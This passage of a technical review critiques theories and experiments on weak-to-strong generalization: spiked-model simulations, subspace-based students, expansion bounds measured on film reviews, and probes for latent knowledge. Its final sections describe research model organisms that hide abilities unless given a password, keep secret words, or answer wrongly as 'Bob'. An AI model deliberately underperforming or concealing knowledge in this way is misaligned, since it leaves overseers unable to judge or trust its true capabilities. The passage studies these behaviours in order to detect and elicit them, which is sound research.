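The third sweep varies the supervisor's correlation with the truth in place of $\phi$, the quantity in the third condition. Yao and colleagues could not set $\phi$ directly, because it depends on the curve, the inputs and both models' directions together. They varied the correlation, reasoning that a better supervisor has a smaller bias. But this also changes the distance the student has to beat, from 1.38 for the worst supervisor to 0.32 for the best. A student can therefore get closer to the truth as its supervisor improves and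 still go from success to failure.

Although $\phi$ is hard to set, it can be calculated, because everything that determines it is planted. The third condition never allows $\phi$ to exceed $0.71\mu$, however large the basin. With the cubic curve, a signal strength of 15 and an alignment of 0.6, a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5 has a bias of at least $18\mu$, if its error is again unrelated to the spike's. Even a supervisor with a correlation of 0.95 has a bias of about $3\mu$. Students that overtook their supervisors in such settings did so even though the condition was violated. This is not a contradiction, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it means that the sweep provides little evidence about where the real limit lies.

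### An easier concept than the theorem requires

The theorem is about concepts with an information exponent of at least 3, which requires the average slope $E[f'(z)]$ to be zero for $z = v_*^\top x$. The cubic has this property when $z$ has variance 1. In the spiked model, however, the variance of $z$ is $1 + \lambda\rho^2$, so

$$E[f'(z)] = E[3z^2 - 3] = 3(1+\lambda\rho^2) - 3 = 3\lambda\rho^2.$$

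With a signal strength of 15 and an alignment of 0.5, the average slope is 11.25. A linear trend then accounts for about 48% of the variance in the labels, and the information exponent is 1. Rescaling $z$ to variance 1 before applying the curve would bring the slope back to zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues include this rescaling in their definition of the model, but nothing in the description of these simulations suggests that Yao and colleagues did the same.

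Without it, the planted concept meets the requirement of the theorem about random starts only when the spike is irrelevant to the task. The theorem does not apply to the other cases, so the failure of badly aligned students does not confirm it. Those students may have failed because of the size of their outputs, as in Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' result, or because the plane contained little that was better than the supervisor.

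Because the variance along the spike is large, a student can also be closer to the truth than its supervisor and still predict less accurately. Yao and colleagues define success as a lower prediction error than the supervisor's, but their plots show distance from the truth. Suppose the alignment is 0.6 and the supervisor's error is unrelated to the spike's. Before fine-tuning, the student's distance from the truth is 0.89, compared with 1.0 for the supervisor. Yet its average squared error is about 35,600, compared with 2,600 for the supervisor and 3,300 for a model that always predicts zero, because the cubic greatly magnifies the student's large inputs along the spike. The student predicts better than the supervisor before fine-tuning only once the alignment reaches roughly 0.8. Fine-tuning changes these errors, but the paper's plots don't show by how much.

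### The size of the basin

The theory guarantees only a very small basin. Yao and colleagues calculated a guaranteed radius of 6.1 degrees for a smoothed ReLU, 2.7 degrees for a variant of leaky ReLU and 0.6 degrees for a tanh curve with a linear term subtracted. These are worst-case figures, and the observed basin was about 50 degrees.

Both ends of this comparison are unreliable. The ReLU curve has a linear trend and the leaky ReLU variant has a quadratic one, so only the tanh curve can satisfy the theorem's requirement. The paper subtracts $0.380z$ to remove the tanh curve's linear trend, but the correct coefficient is about 0.597, and with that value the paper's formula gives a radius of about 1.1 degrees. All three calculations use a signal strength of 0.05, at which PCA found only noise in the alignment sweep. At the strength of 15 used in most of the simulations, the guaranteed radius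 for the smoothed ReLU shrinks from 6.1 degrees to about 0.4.

The figure of 50 degrees comes from a separate simulation with the curve $f(z) = 2\tanh^3(z)$, where both the alignment and the supervisor's correlation were 0.65. Yao and colleagues simulated the student's pre-training and measured the gradients at each step. The student settled between 49.4 and 55.1 degrees from the truth, depending on the signal strength. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of 49.5 degrees, so pre-training had just moved the student to the spike, which the experimenters had placed at that angle. Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune the student from there in this simulation.

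The measured gradients are also a concern, because the supervisor's bias was larger than the pull towards the truth at all three signal strengths. At strengths of 5, 15 and 30, the pull was 0.398, 0.245 and 0.185, while the bias was 0.492, 0.288 and 0.218. Yao and colleagues argue that the basin survives at the two higher strengths because $\mu$ exceeds $\phi$ there, but for a basin this wide the third condition requires $\phi$ to be below about $0.42\mu$. Measuring the basin would require starting students at many angles and recording which end up near the truth.

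The simulations support the more modest claim that a student with a useful starting direction can benefit from weak labels if training stops early enough. They do not establish the sharp boundary that the paper also claims to see in its Pythia and OLMo checkpoints.

### Planting a subspace for each task

PCA gives the student a single direction, whereas Awano and Suzuki give it only a subspace that contains the right direction. They also ask whether learning one task makes the student worse at others.

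In the model, the true reward is a sum over tasks, and each task has its own hidden direction inside its own subspace. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The supervisor is a much smaller network that represents only the target task. In the experiment, inputs have 1,024 dimensions and each subspace has 128. There are two tasks, whose hidden directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, have a correlation of 0.3. The student has 64 neurons for task 1, the target, and 512 for task 2.

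The student starts closer to $\theta_1$ if its initial direction lies in the right subspace. A random direction in all 1,024 dimensions has a typical correlation of 0.03 with $\theta_1$, compared with 0.09 for a random direction within the right 128 dimensions. Learning would still start slowly for this concept, a fourth-degree polynomial with an information exponent of 4, because the pull is proportional to the cube of the correlation.

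The weak-to-strong method speeds up learning in two ways. First, the student trains mostly on inputs from the target subspace (90% of them in the experiment), which represents a pretrained model generating its own examples of the task. Second, the method limits the supervisor's label $r$ to a small range and replaces it with $re^r$. For small $r$ this is approximately $r + r^2$, and the squared term has a quadratic trend even though $r$ has none. The transformed labels therefore have an information exponent of 2, which makes the pull proportional to the correlation. For subspaces of $k$ dimensions, Awano and Suzuki prove that about $k^{3/2}$ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary training from a random start needs about $d^3$ examples for this concept.

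After 10,000 steps, the target neurons that had started with favourable signs and a correlation of at least 0.09 reached a correlation of about 0.95 with $\theta_1$. The task 2 neurons kept a correlation of about 1.0 with $\theta_2$. The theorem did not guarantee this outcome, because it omits constants and logarithmic factors that could matter at 128 dimensions.

However, Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target direction and keeps its knowledge of the other task, which the supervisor never had, not because it has a lower error than the supervisor on the same task. The theorem's upper bound on the student's alignment error is no smaller than the supervisor's alignment error. In the experiment, given the noise they describe adding to the supervisor's neurons, those neurons appear to have a correlation of about 0.995 with $\theta_1$, higher than the student's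 0.95.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on the same student

For comparison, Awano and Suzuki fine-tuned the same network on true labels with added noise for the target task, using inputs spread equally over all 1,024 dimensions and no transformation. The target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, which is consistent with a theoretical estimate that convergence takes about 100 million. The task 2 neurons had turned towards the target and reached a correlation of about 0.8 with $\theta_1$.

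This happens because the task 2 neurons begin on $\theta_2$, which gives them a correlation of 0.3 with $\theta_1$, while the target neurons start at about 0.09. The pull toward $\theta_1$ grows with the cube of the correlation, so this difference alone would make it 39 times as strong for the task 2 neurons. But the task 2 group divides its output among eight times as many neurons, which weakens the pull on each by a factor of 8 if both tasks have the same weight in the reward. The pull on each task 2 neuron is still about five times as strong, so the task 2 neurons reach $\theta_1$, the new task's direction, before the target neurons do.

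The overwriting was probably incomplete when the experiment stopped. For this arm, Awano and Suzuki plot only the correlation with $\theta_1$. Since the two hidden directions are correlated, a neuron whose correlation with $\theta_1$ is 0.8 can still have a correlation of up to 0.81 with $\theta_2$. According to their theorem, such neurons eventually align almost fully with $\theta_1$, which would leave a correlation of about 0.3 with $\theta_2$.

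### Which difference protects the other task

The two arms differ in the source of the labels, the distribution of the inputs, the transformation, the learning rate and the number of steps. The experiment alone cannot show which of these differences matter, but the theory helps.

In the theorem, the weak supervisor's errors only limit how accurate the student can become, and that limit would be looser with true labels. The same method should therefore work at least as well with true labels, so the comparison is not evidence that weak supervision is safer than correct supervision.

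Awano and Suzuki attribute the protection to the inputs and the transformation together. Inputs from the target subspace can push a neuron only within that subspace, so they affect task 2 neurons only through their overlap with it. They also argue that ordinary fine-tuning could not match the weak-to-strong method by adopting the transformation, because it uses a fixed dataset. They model that dataset as inputs spread over all dimensions, and any method needs on the order of $d$ such examples to find the direction. The weak-to-strong method needs only about $k^{3/2}$ examples, which is fewer when $k < d^{2/3}$.

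This argument is about the number of examples, not forgetting, and the experiment falls outside the range where it applies. With $d = 1{,}024$, $d^{2/3}$ is about 102, but the subspaces have 128 dimensions, and the weak-to-strong arm used 10,000 examples, roughly ten times $d$. The argument also depends on which inputs are used for ordinary fine-tuning. People normally fine-tune a language model for a task on examples of that task, which would be closer to the inputs in the weak-to-strong arm.

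For forgetting, the transformation looks more important than narrowing the inputs. With untransformed labels, a neuron's average pull towards $\theta_1$ depends only on its correlation with $\theta_1$, whether the inputs fill the whole space or just the target subspace. Narrowing the inputs alone would reduce noise and allow faster training, but the task 2 neurons would keep their fivefold advantage. The transformation changes how the pull depends on correlation, so an initial advantage matters less.

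Drawing the inputs from the target subspace does not protect the other task by itself, because the labels also matter. The paper's proof requires the target curve to be even, meaning that it gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$. For other polynomials, the transformed labels have a linear trend, which pushes every neuron towards $\theta_1$ with a constant force, however weakly the neuron correlates with $\theta_1$. Awano and Suzuki note that task 2 neurons would then lose their feature.

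It is unclear whether the transformation would be enough without the narrower inputs. Testing every combination of the three main differences would take eight arms, and Awano and Suzuki ran two. The most useful addition would be ordinary fine-tuning with transformed true labels and inputs from the whole space. This should be feasible at these sizes, since the 20-million-step run took about ten hours on ordinary processors and transformed labels should need far fewer steps.

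The student may also keep a feature but stop using it. Awano and Suzuki analyse only the first layer, which holds the directions, and leave open how to train the second layer, which decides how much each neuron counts. They point out that the standard way of fitting the second layer would push the weights of the task 2 neurons towards zero, because the supervisor's labels contain no information about task 2. The student would still have the right directions for task 2 but would not use them when predicting the reward.

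## Measuring expansion with a rule-based supervisor on real text

The simulations of pre-training reduce a student's knowledge to a few directions. Lang and colleagues instead describe that knowledge by which examples the student treats as similar. Their expansion condition requires wrongly labelled and unlabelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. They tried to measure it on film reviews, in a semi-synthetic testbed where the reviews and the student's pretrained representation were natural but the supervisor was a rule about two words.

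### From neighbours to an error bound

The theory treats each true class, such as all the negative reviews, separately. Within a class, let $G$ be the examples the supervisor labels correctly, $W$ the ones it labels wrongly and $T$ the ones it abstains on. The supervisor's error rate $\alpha$ is the share of the class's labelled examples that are in $W$, and it must be below one half.

Each example $x$ has a set of neighbours $N(x)$, which the researcher can define in any symmetric way. For text, the neighbours might be fluent paraphrases. For a set $U$ of examples, $N(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of examples in $U$. A student is robust at $x$ if it gives the same label to $x$ and every example in $N(x)$.

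Now take two sets $A$ and $B$ and a family of subsets of $B$. The family satisfies $(c,q)$-expansion on $(A,B)$ if every $U$ in the family that makes up more than a fraction $q$ of $B$ also satisfies

$$P(N(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B).$$

For instance, a set containing half of $B$ must have neighbours making up more than $c/2$ of $A$.

For pseudolabel correction, $B$ is $G$ and $A$ is $W$. Each student that training could produce contributes one set to the family, which contains the examples in $G$ where that student is both right and robust. If one of these examples has a neighbour in $W$, the student also labels the neighbour correctly, because it gives both the same label and they belong to the same class.

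For two labels and a student that is robust everywhere, the error bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let $r_G$ and $r_W$ be the shares of $G$ and $W$ that the student labels correctly. It disagrees with the supervisor when it is wrong on $G$ or right on $W$, so its disagreement rate is

$$D = (1-\alpha)(1-r_G) + \alpha r_W.$$

Its true error is $(1-\alpha)(1-r_G) + \alpha(1-r_W)$, and subtracting one from the other gives

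$$\text{error} = D + \alpha(1-2r_W).$$

Expansion guarantees that $r_W$ is at least $c\,r_G$. The theorem also limits $D$ to at most $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$, which forces $r_G$ to be at least three quarters. Substituting gives the last two terms of Lang and colleagues' bound for pseudolabel correction:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu + D + \alpha\left(1-\frac{3}{2}c\right).$$

Here $\nu$ is the share of labelled examples where the student is not robust. When $\nu$ is above zero, the limit on $D$ applies to the share of examples where the student either disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust. The theorem also requires $q < \frac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$.

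Coverage expansion needs two families of subsets of $T$. The student's robust mistakes must expand to $G$, and its robust correct answers must expand to $W$. A mistake on an unlabelled example then forces mistakes on its neighbours in $G$, while a correct answer forces corrections on its neighbours in $W$. Both cause disagreement with the supervisor, so a student with low disagreement cannot make many mistakes on $T$. If $\nu_T$ is the share of $T$ where the student is not robust, the bound is

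$$\text{error on } T \le \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\nu_T + \max\left(q,\ \frac{D-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right),$$

provided that $D + \nu_T < c(1-q-\alpha)$.

Real classifiers are rarely robust in this strict sense, since almost any text has some paraphrase that changes the prediction. Lang and colleagues also prove versions in which a student may give a different label to a fraction $\eta$ of an example's neighbours. For example, if a random neighbour gets a different label 2% of the time on average, at most 10% of examples can have a different label from more than 20% of their neighbours. Allowing these disagreements requires a stricter condition on expansion, which must not depend on a small share of the links between examples. Shin and colleagues build their theory of overlap density on this relaxed version.

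### Ten examples

Suppose one class has ten equally likely examples. The supervisor labels $g_1$ to $g_8$ correctly and $b_1$ and $b_2$ wrongly, so $\alpha = 0.2$. Example $b_1$ has neighbours $g_1$ to $g_4$, $b_2$ has neighbours $g_5$ and $g_6$, and $g_7$ and $g_8$ have none. With $q = 0.25$, a set counts only if it contains at least three of the eight correctly labelled examples.

If any such set can occur, we can find the expansion constant by grouping the sets based on which wrongly labelled examples they reach. Within each group, the largest set has the lowest ratio.

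| Wrongly labelled examples reached | Largest set | Share of $G$ | Share of $W$ reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $g_7, g_8$ | 1/4 | 0 | Too small to count |
| Only $b_2$ | $g_5$ to $g_8$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only $b_1$ | $g_1$ to $g_4$, $g_7, g_8$ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both | All eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest ratio is 2/3. Since the definition has a strict inequality, $c$ can be anything just under that.

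A student that is right everywhere is also robust everywhere, and it disagrees with the supervisor on $b_1$ and $b_2$. Its bound is therefore about

$$0.2 + 0.2\left(1-\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\right) = 0.2.$$

This is the supervisor's error rate, although the student's true error is 0. The bound is loose because it assumes only that the student corrects half of $W$, when the student corrects all of it. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that doesn't fix $r_G$ at three quarters. It gives 0.16, which is the error of a hypothetical student that has the same disagreement rate but is right on 90% of $G$ and 60% of $W$.

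The result also depends on which students are possible, even when the examples, supervisor and neighbours stay the same. Suppose every available student gives a single label to the group $b_1, g_1, \ldots, g_4$ and a single label to the group $b_2, g_5, \ldots, g_8$. The set with ratio 2/3 can no longer occur, and the constant rises to just under 1. For the student that is right everywhere, the simple bound then falls to about 0.1 and the tighter one to about 0.

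A student that copies the supervisor shows why robustness matters. It never disagrees with the supervisor, so $D = 0$, but its true error is 0.2. Without the robustness condition, the simple bound would wrongly put its error at about 0. The theorem excludes this student because eight of the ten examples have at least one neighbour that it labels differently.

Expansion in the other direction would give a better result here. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues, which Lang and colleagues adapt to this setting, requires the student's mistakes in $W$ to have enough neighbours in $G$. In this example, the expansion constant in that direction is just under 1/2, and the theorem requires only 1/4. It shows that the student that is right everywhere has zero error. Intuitively, a robust student must give each group of neighbours a single label. The supervisor labelled most of each group correctly,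 so the label that fits the group best is the true one.

### Replacing enumeration on film reviews

A set of 100 correctly labelled examples has about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to check one by one. Deciding whether all subsets expand is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The theorems require expansion only for the sets that students can produce, but Lang and colleagues leave open whether these are any easier to check.

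The experiment used IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. It abstains when the counts are equal, so it labels only 6% of reviews. The student is a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers.

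Because a sample of reviews rarely contains paraphrases of each other, Lang and colleagues generated the neighbours. For a negative review that calls a film an "incredible burden" and is therefore labelled positive, they proceeded as follows:

1. They paraphrased the review with a language model that they prevented from using either word, which gave an unlabelled neighbour.
2. They had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence of this paraphrase to include "horrible", which gave a correctly labelled neighbour.
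3. At each step, they rejected texts whose sentiment seemed to have changed, as judged by a classifier trained on true labels.

Because the supervisor is simple, changing one word is enough to move a review between $G$, $W$ and $T$. It would be much harder to move a review into a chosen set if the supervisor were a language model.

The estimated expansion of a set $U$ is the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose generated neighbour fell in $U$, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews in $U$. If we ignore robustness, this ratio is the student's accuracy on the rewritten reviews divided by its accuracy on the correctly labelled originals.

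They replaced the search over all sets with five training runs. Each run trained a student on a random 80% of the reviews the supervisor had labelled and stopped early based on how well the student predicted the supervisor's labels on the rest. They took one set from each student for each measurement and reported the smallest ratio.

### Results on labelled reviews

The first table covers the reviews the supervisor labelled. The disagreement and the student's error are the worst values from the five runs, and the bound is the tighter version.

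| | Label 0 (negative) | Label 1 (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from $G$ to $W$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with supervisor | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error, and the student improved on the supervisor. For positive reviews, the bound is above the supervisor's error, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the supervisor. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases with pseudolabel correction from cases without it.

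That is a strong conclusion to draw from two labels. An upper bound above the supervisor's error also doesn't predict failure, because the student's error could be anywhere below the bound. On positive reviews, the five students averaged 69.1% accuracy, slightly better than the supervisor's 67.1%.

The worst student on positive reviews probably corrected some labels. If its disagreement and error come from the same run, the formula $\text{error} = D + \alpha(1-2r_W)$ implies that it corrected about 41% of the supervisor's mistakes. But it also mislabelled about 23% of the reviews the supervisor had got right, and these new mistakes outnumbered the corrections.

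The error of 0.04 on negative reviews is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which gives an average accuracy of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs. With those figures, at least one run must have had an error of about 5% or more. Unless the two tables use different samples, the worst student's error was therefore at or slightly above the bound of 0.05, though still well below the supervisor's 0.11.

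For negative reviews, the evidence for correction holds even if the expansion estimate is fairly far off. With the other figures unchanged, the bound stays below the supervisor's error as long as expansion is above about 0.59, and the measured value is 0.848. For positive reviews, expansion would have to rise from 0.497 to about 0.56 before the bound guaranteed any correction.

The same data, however, meet Wei and colleagues' condition only for negative reviews. For those, the measured expansion from $W$ to $G$ was 0.17, and their theorem needs more than 0.12. For positive reviews it was 0.32, below the 0.49 that the theorem needs it to exceed, so the theorem doesn't apply. A dataset can therefore expand enough for one theorem and too little for another, and the claim that it "satisfies expansion" means little without the direction and the family of sets.

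### Results on unlabelled reviews

The second table covers the 94% of reviews on which the supervisor abstained. An earlier bound by Fu and colleagues counts every unlabelled example as an error, so it is at least 0.94 here.

| | Label 0 (negative) | Label 1 (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from $T$ to $G$ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion from $T$ to $W$ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
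| Student's error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The supervisor gives no label to these reviews, so the natural comparison is with random guessing, which has an error of 0.5. The student did much better on both labels. Here too the bound is a tighter version, which allows the two expansion values to differ:

$$\max\left(q,\ \frac{D-c_2\alpha}{c_1-(c_1+c_2)\alpha}\right),$$

where $c_1$ is the expansion from $T$ to $G$ and $c_2$ the expansion from $T$ to $W$.

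For negative reviews, this bound is sensitive to small changes in $c_1$ because its numerator and denominator are both close to zero. When calculated from the rounded figures, the bound rises to about 0.47 if $c_1$ is 0.15 instead of 0.16, and falls to about 0.28 if $c_1$ is 0.17. The theorem's condition on $D+\nu_T$ also fails if the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of the unlabelled negative reviews, even with $q = 0$. For positive reviews, the limit is about 21%.

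Coverage expansion depended on the student's representation. Lang and colleagues trained a second student on the same labels, using only word counts as features. It reproduced the supervisor's labels exactly and classified every unlabelled review as negative. Its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student. This comparison changes the representation but keeps the supervisor fixed, so it would have been a good test of whether measured expansion predicts success. However, the paper gives expansion values only for SentenceBERT.

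### Errors in the measurement

The expansion estimate tends to be too low because the neighbour generator returns only one neighbour for each review, and a review can have a neighbour in $U$ even if the generated one falls outside it. For a fixed $U$, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true expansion, apart from sampling error.

This holds only if the generated texts are real neighbours. Lang and colleagues define neighbours as outputs of the paraphrasing model, but the correctly labelled neighbours also went through GPT-4, so they are paraphrases of paraphrases. Counting them as neighbours enlarges the neighbourhood over which the student must be robust. The sentiment check is also imperfect, because a classifier trained on true labels with the same features has a 10.6% error rate.

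The limited search has the opposite effect, because it can miss the set with the lowest ratio. In the ten-point example, one of the 219 sets large enough to count has the ratio 2/3. Five sets chosen at random would include it about 2% of the time. The five retrained students are not a random choice, but they are similar to one another because any two shared most of their training data. The reported figure could therefore be above or below the true constant.

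The search is less of a problem for the five students. The proof of the bound for each student uses only that student's own set, so the smallest of the five ratios covers all five. The uncertainty is about students that nobody trained, which are the ones a guarantee would be useful for.

Lang and colleagues prove that expansion measured on a sample approximates expansion in the population, with an error that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n is the number of examples from which neighbours are generated and $d$ is the complexity of the sets. For a linear classifier, $d$ is about the number of features. SentenceBERT has 768 features, while the supervisor mislabels only about 100 negative and 160 positive reviews in a test set of 25,000. For samples this small, the theorem's error bound is far larger than the measured expansion values.

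The reported bounds also omit the robustness terms, and the example of the copying student shows that a bound without them can be false. The omission may not matter much for pseudolabel correction on negative reviews. If the measured expansion is right, that bound would stay below the supervisor's error even if the student were non-robust on about a quarter of the labelled negative reviews. The coverage bound for negative reviews has no such margin.

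*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also objects that the theory assumes a kind of robust student that improves only by underfitting the supervisor's labels, which leaves out benign overfitting. This is only partly right, because $D$ measures disagreement over all inputs, and a student can fit every training label but still disagree with the supervisor on other inputs. But a student that memorises a wrong label will often be non-robust around that example, which makes the omitted terms more important.

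Measuring expansion requires true labels, and anyone who has them can measure the student's error directly. Lang and colleagues present the procedure as a way to test whether their assumptions are realistic, not as a way to predict success without true labels.

### Later measurements

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation on microscope images of rat brains. The supervisor was the Segment Anything Model, a general image model, with simple rules to clean up its outlines of cell nuclei. The student was a network designed to separate overlapping nuclei. The team annotated 100 image tiles from the training set by hand and treated each patch around a nucleus as an example to classify.

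Unlike Lang and colleagues, they kept the robustness term. They measured an expansion of 0.43, a non-robust share of 0.15 and a disagreement of 0.17. The supervisor's error was 0.19 and the student's 0.16, with a bound of 0.32.

Bai and colleagues consider this bound reasonably close to the observed error. But it is well above the supervisor's error, so it doesn't guarantee any correction. The tighter version of the theorem would give about 0.25 with the same figures, which is still too high to guarantee correction. The student's improvement is evidence of pseudolabel correction, but the expansion is too small for these bounds to explain it.

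Other papers use the theory without measuring expansion in this way. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) used the same language model as supervisor and student. The supervisor saw labelled examples in its prompt, while the student saw only the question and learned from the supervisor's answers through a small set of added weights. With 16 examples in the prompt and 100 unlabelled training questions, Llama 3 students scored 2.6 to 11.9 points higher than ordinary prompting with the same number of examples. Jukić and Šnajder attribute the gain to pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion.

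*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) tests a related idea by measuring how sharply a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. This is a proxy for robustness, but a student can be very robust even when none of its wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bounds to explain why its training method should help. *COSMOS* (2026), which concerns models trained across many separate devices, assumes a version of expansion.

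## Language models trained to hold known knowledge or make known errors

In Lang and colleagues' film-review experiment, nobody knew in advance what SentenceBERT had learned about sentiment. The usual case for weak-to-strong generalization assumes that the student already has the relevant knowledge, so the supervisor only has to bring it out. Burns and colleagues reason, for example, that a model that can generate complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. When a student trained on natural data does no better than its supervisor, it may lack the knowledge or hold it in a form that the supervisor's labels don't bring out.

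Some researchers separate these cases by fine-tuning a pretrained language model to give right answers in one situation and known wrong answers in another. An experimenter can write a function directly into the weights of a small network, but nobody can do this with a language model that has billions of weights, so the experimenter chooses the training examples and then checks the model's answers. These checks establish what the model can do, but not how it stores the knowledge.

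### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each question mentions a person, and the training answer is correct if that person is Alice but follows a fixed wrong rule if it is Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. For product reviews, he judges the sentiment by whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words. Because these errors are systematic, a student cannot average them out as it could randomly flipped labels.

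The team then tried to read the right answers from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while the model answered as Bob. They used linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the activations of one layer. These probes are much like the linear students in the earlier theories.

A probe fitted to Alice's questions can learn to report either whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true. These two rules give the same answers on Alice's questions but not on Bob's. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues also changed the difficulty, fitting probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This setup imitates a supervisor who can check only easy answers. They measured the difficulty of an addition problem by the size of its smaller number, and that of a review question by how badly a series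 of Pythia models predicted the answer.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The floor was a probe fitted to Bob's answers, and the ceiling was one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when the difficulty stayed the same. It recovered 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, where its AUROC was 0.79, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87.

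The share of the gap recovered can be misleading for individual tasks. In arithmetic, Bob's rule rejects true results and accepts false ones, so the floor is below 0.5 and even guessing recovers part of the gap. The last two columns below are calculated from the published floors, ceilings and shares.

| Task (easy to hard) | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered | Implied AUROC | Share recovered by guessing |
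|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 | −63% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 | −9% |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 | 25% |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 | 43% |

The probes for sentiment were nearly perfect, while those for squaring were only moderately better than chance. On two other datasets, capital cities and book authors, the models had trouble learning Bob's rule, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and the ratio is not very informative.

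Because the experimenters also had the correct answers to Bob's questions, they could check whether the model's activations still encoded them. A probe fitted to correct answers in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, so the activations encoded the correct answers almost equally clearly in both. Where the transferred probes fell short, it was mainly because they generalized imperfectly, not because the model had lost the knowledge.

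Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the kind of question it was trained on as it did at the best layer. Applying this rule requires only Alice's easy questions.

All the labels in these transfer tests were correct, so the tests don't show whether a student can overcome its supervisor's mistakes. In a more relevant test, run in the opposite direction, probes fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's contexts did not switch to the correct answers that the model gave in Alice's. The activations evidently held both rules, and the labels determined which one a probe learned. A supervisor that consistently made Bob's mistakes would probably have passed them on to its student.

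Mallen and colleagues also describe a harder case that their design leaves out. A model might never track the truth internally but still give the right answer wherever people can check. Researchers would then have no equivalent of Alice's contexts to train a probe on.

### Later tests of reading out knowledge

EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, used the quirky models to test a more elaborate probe. It looked for a direction in the activations that gave similar scores to paraphrases of a statement and opposite scores to its negation, and it could also use labels. With a standard question format, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers. A much simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reached 0.63. The team called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful, which would have been hard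 to establish without a known right answer for every question that Bob got wrong.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt, so the model had to infer the word rather than memorise it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to three families of secret-keeping models and released them as a public benchmark. It is easy to check whether a method has found a single secret, but finding one is a different problem from learning a whole labelling function from a supervisor's imperfect labels.

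### Hidden abilities of known strength

Experiments with password-locked models again include the supervisor's mistakes. These models show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) used them to measure how much of a hidden ability returns when someone without the password trains the model further.

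The score with the password is a better ceiling than the score after training on true labels, because that training can also teach the student something new. Here the researchers could measure the ability before the new training began.

The experiments covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. After training on demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B, the password-locked models got more answers right than Llama 7B did, but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Good demonstrations worked much better. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred.

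Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it was too hard for the locked model to imitate Llama 7B completely, including its mistakes. Early stopping does not seem to be the main explanation. When they tracked accuracy during training on demonstrations of intermediate quality, it rose above its final level only in mathematics, and only slightly.

In another check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from the weak model whose performance the locked models already matched without the password. These demonstrations should have added nothing, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training can apparently weaken the lock whatever the examples contain. The researchers argue that this effect is small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, but the gain from Llama 7B's demonstrations was smaller, so the effect could account for a larger share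 of it.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested models on finding security flaws in code. Two training steps on a weaker model's answers raised a password-locked model's success rate on hard items from 0.7% to 61.4%, but the same training lowered the rate of the original, unlocked model from 71.2% to 23.5%.

### Does the student's prior favour the truth?

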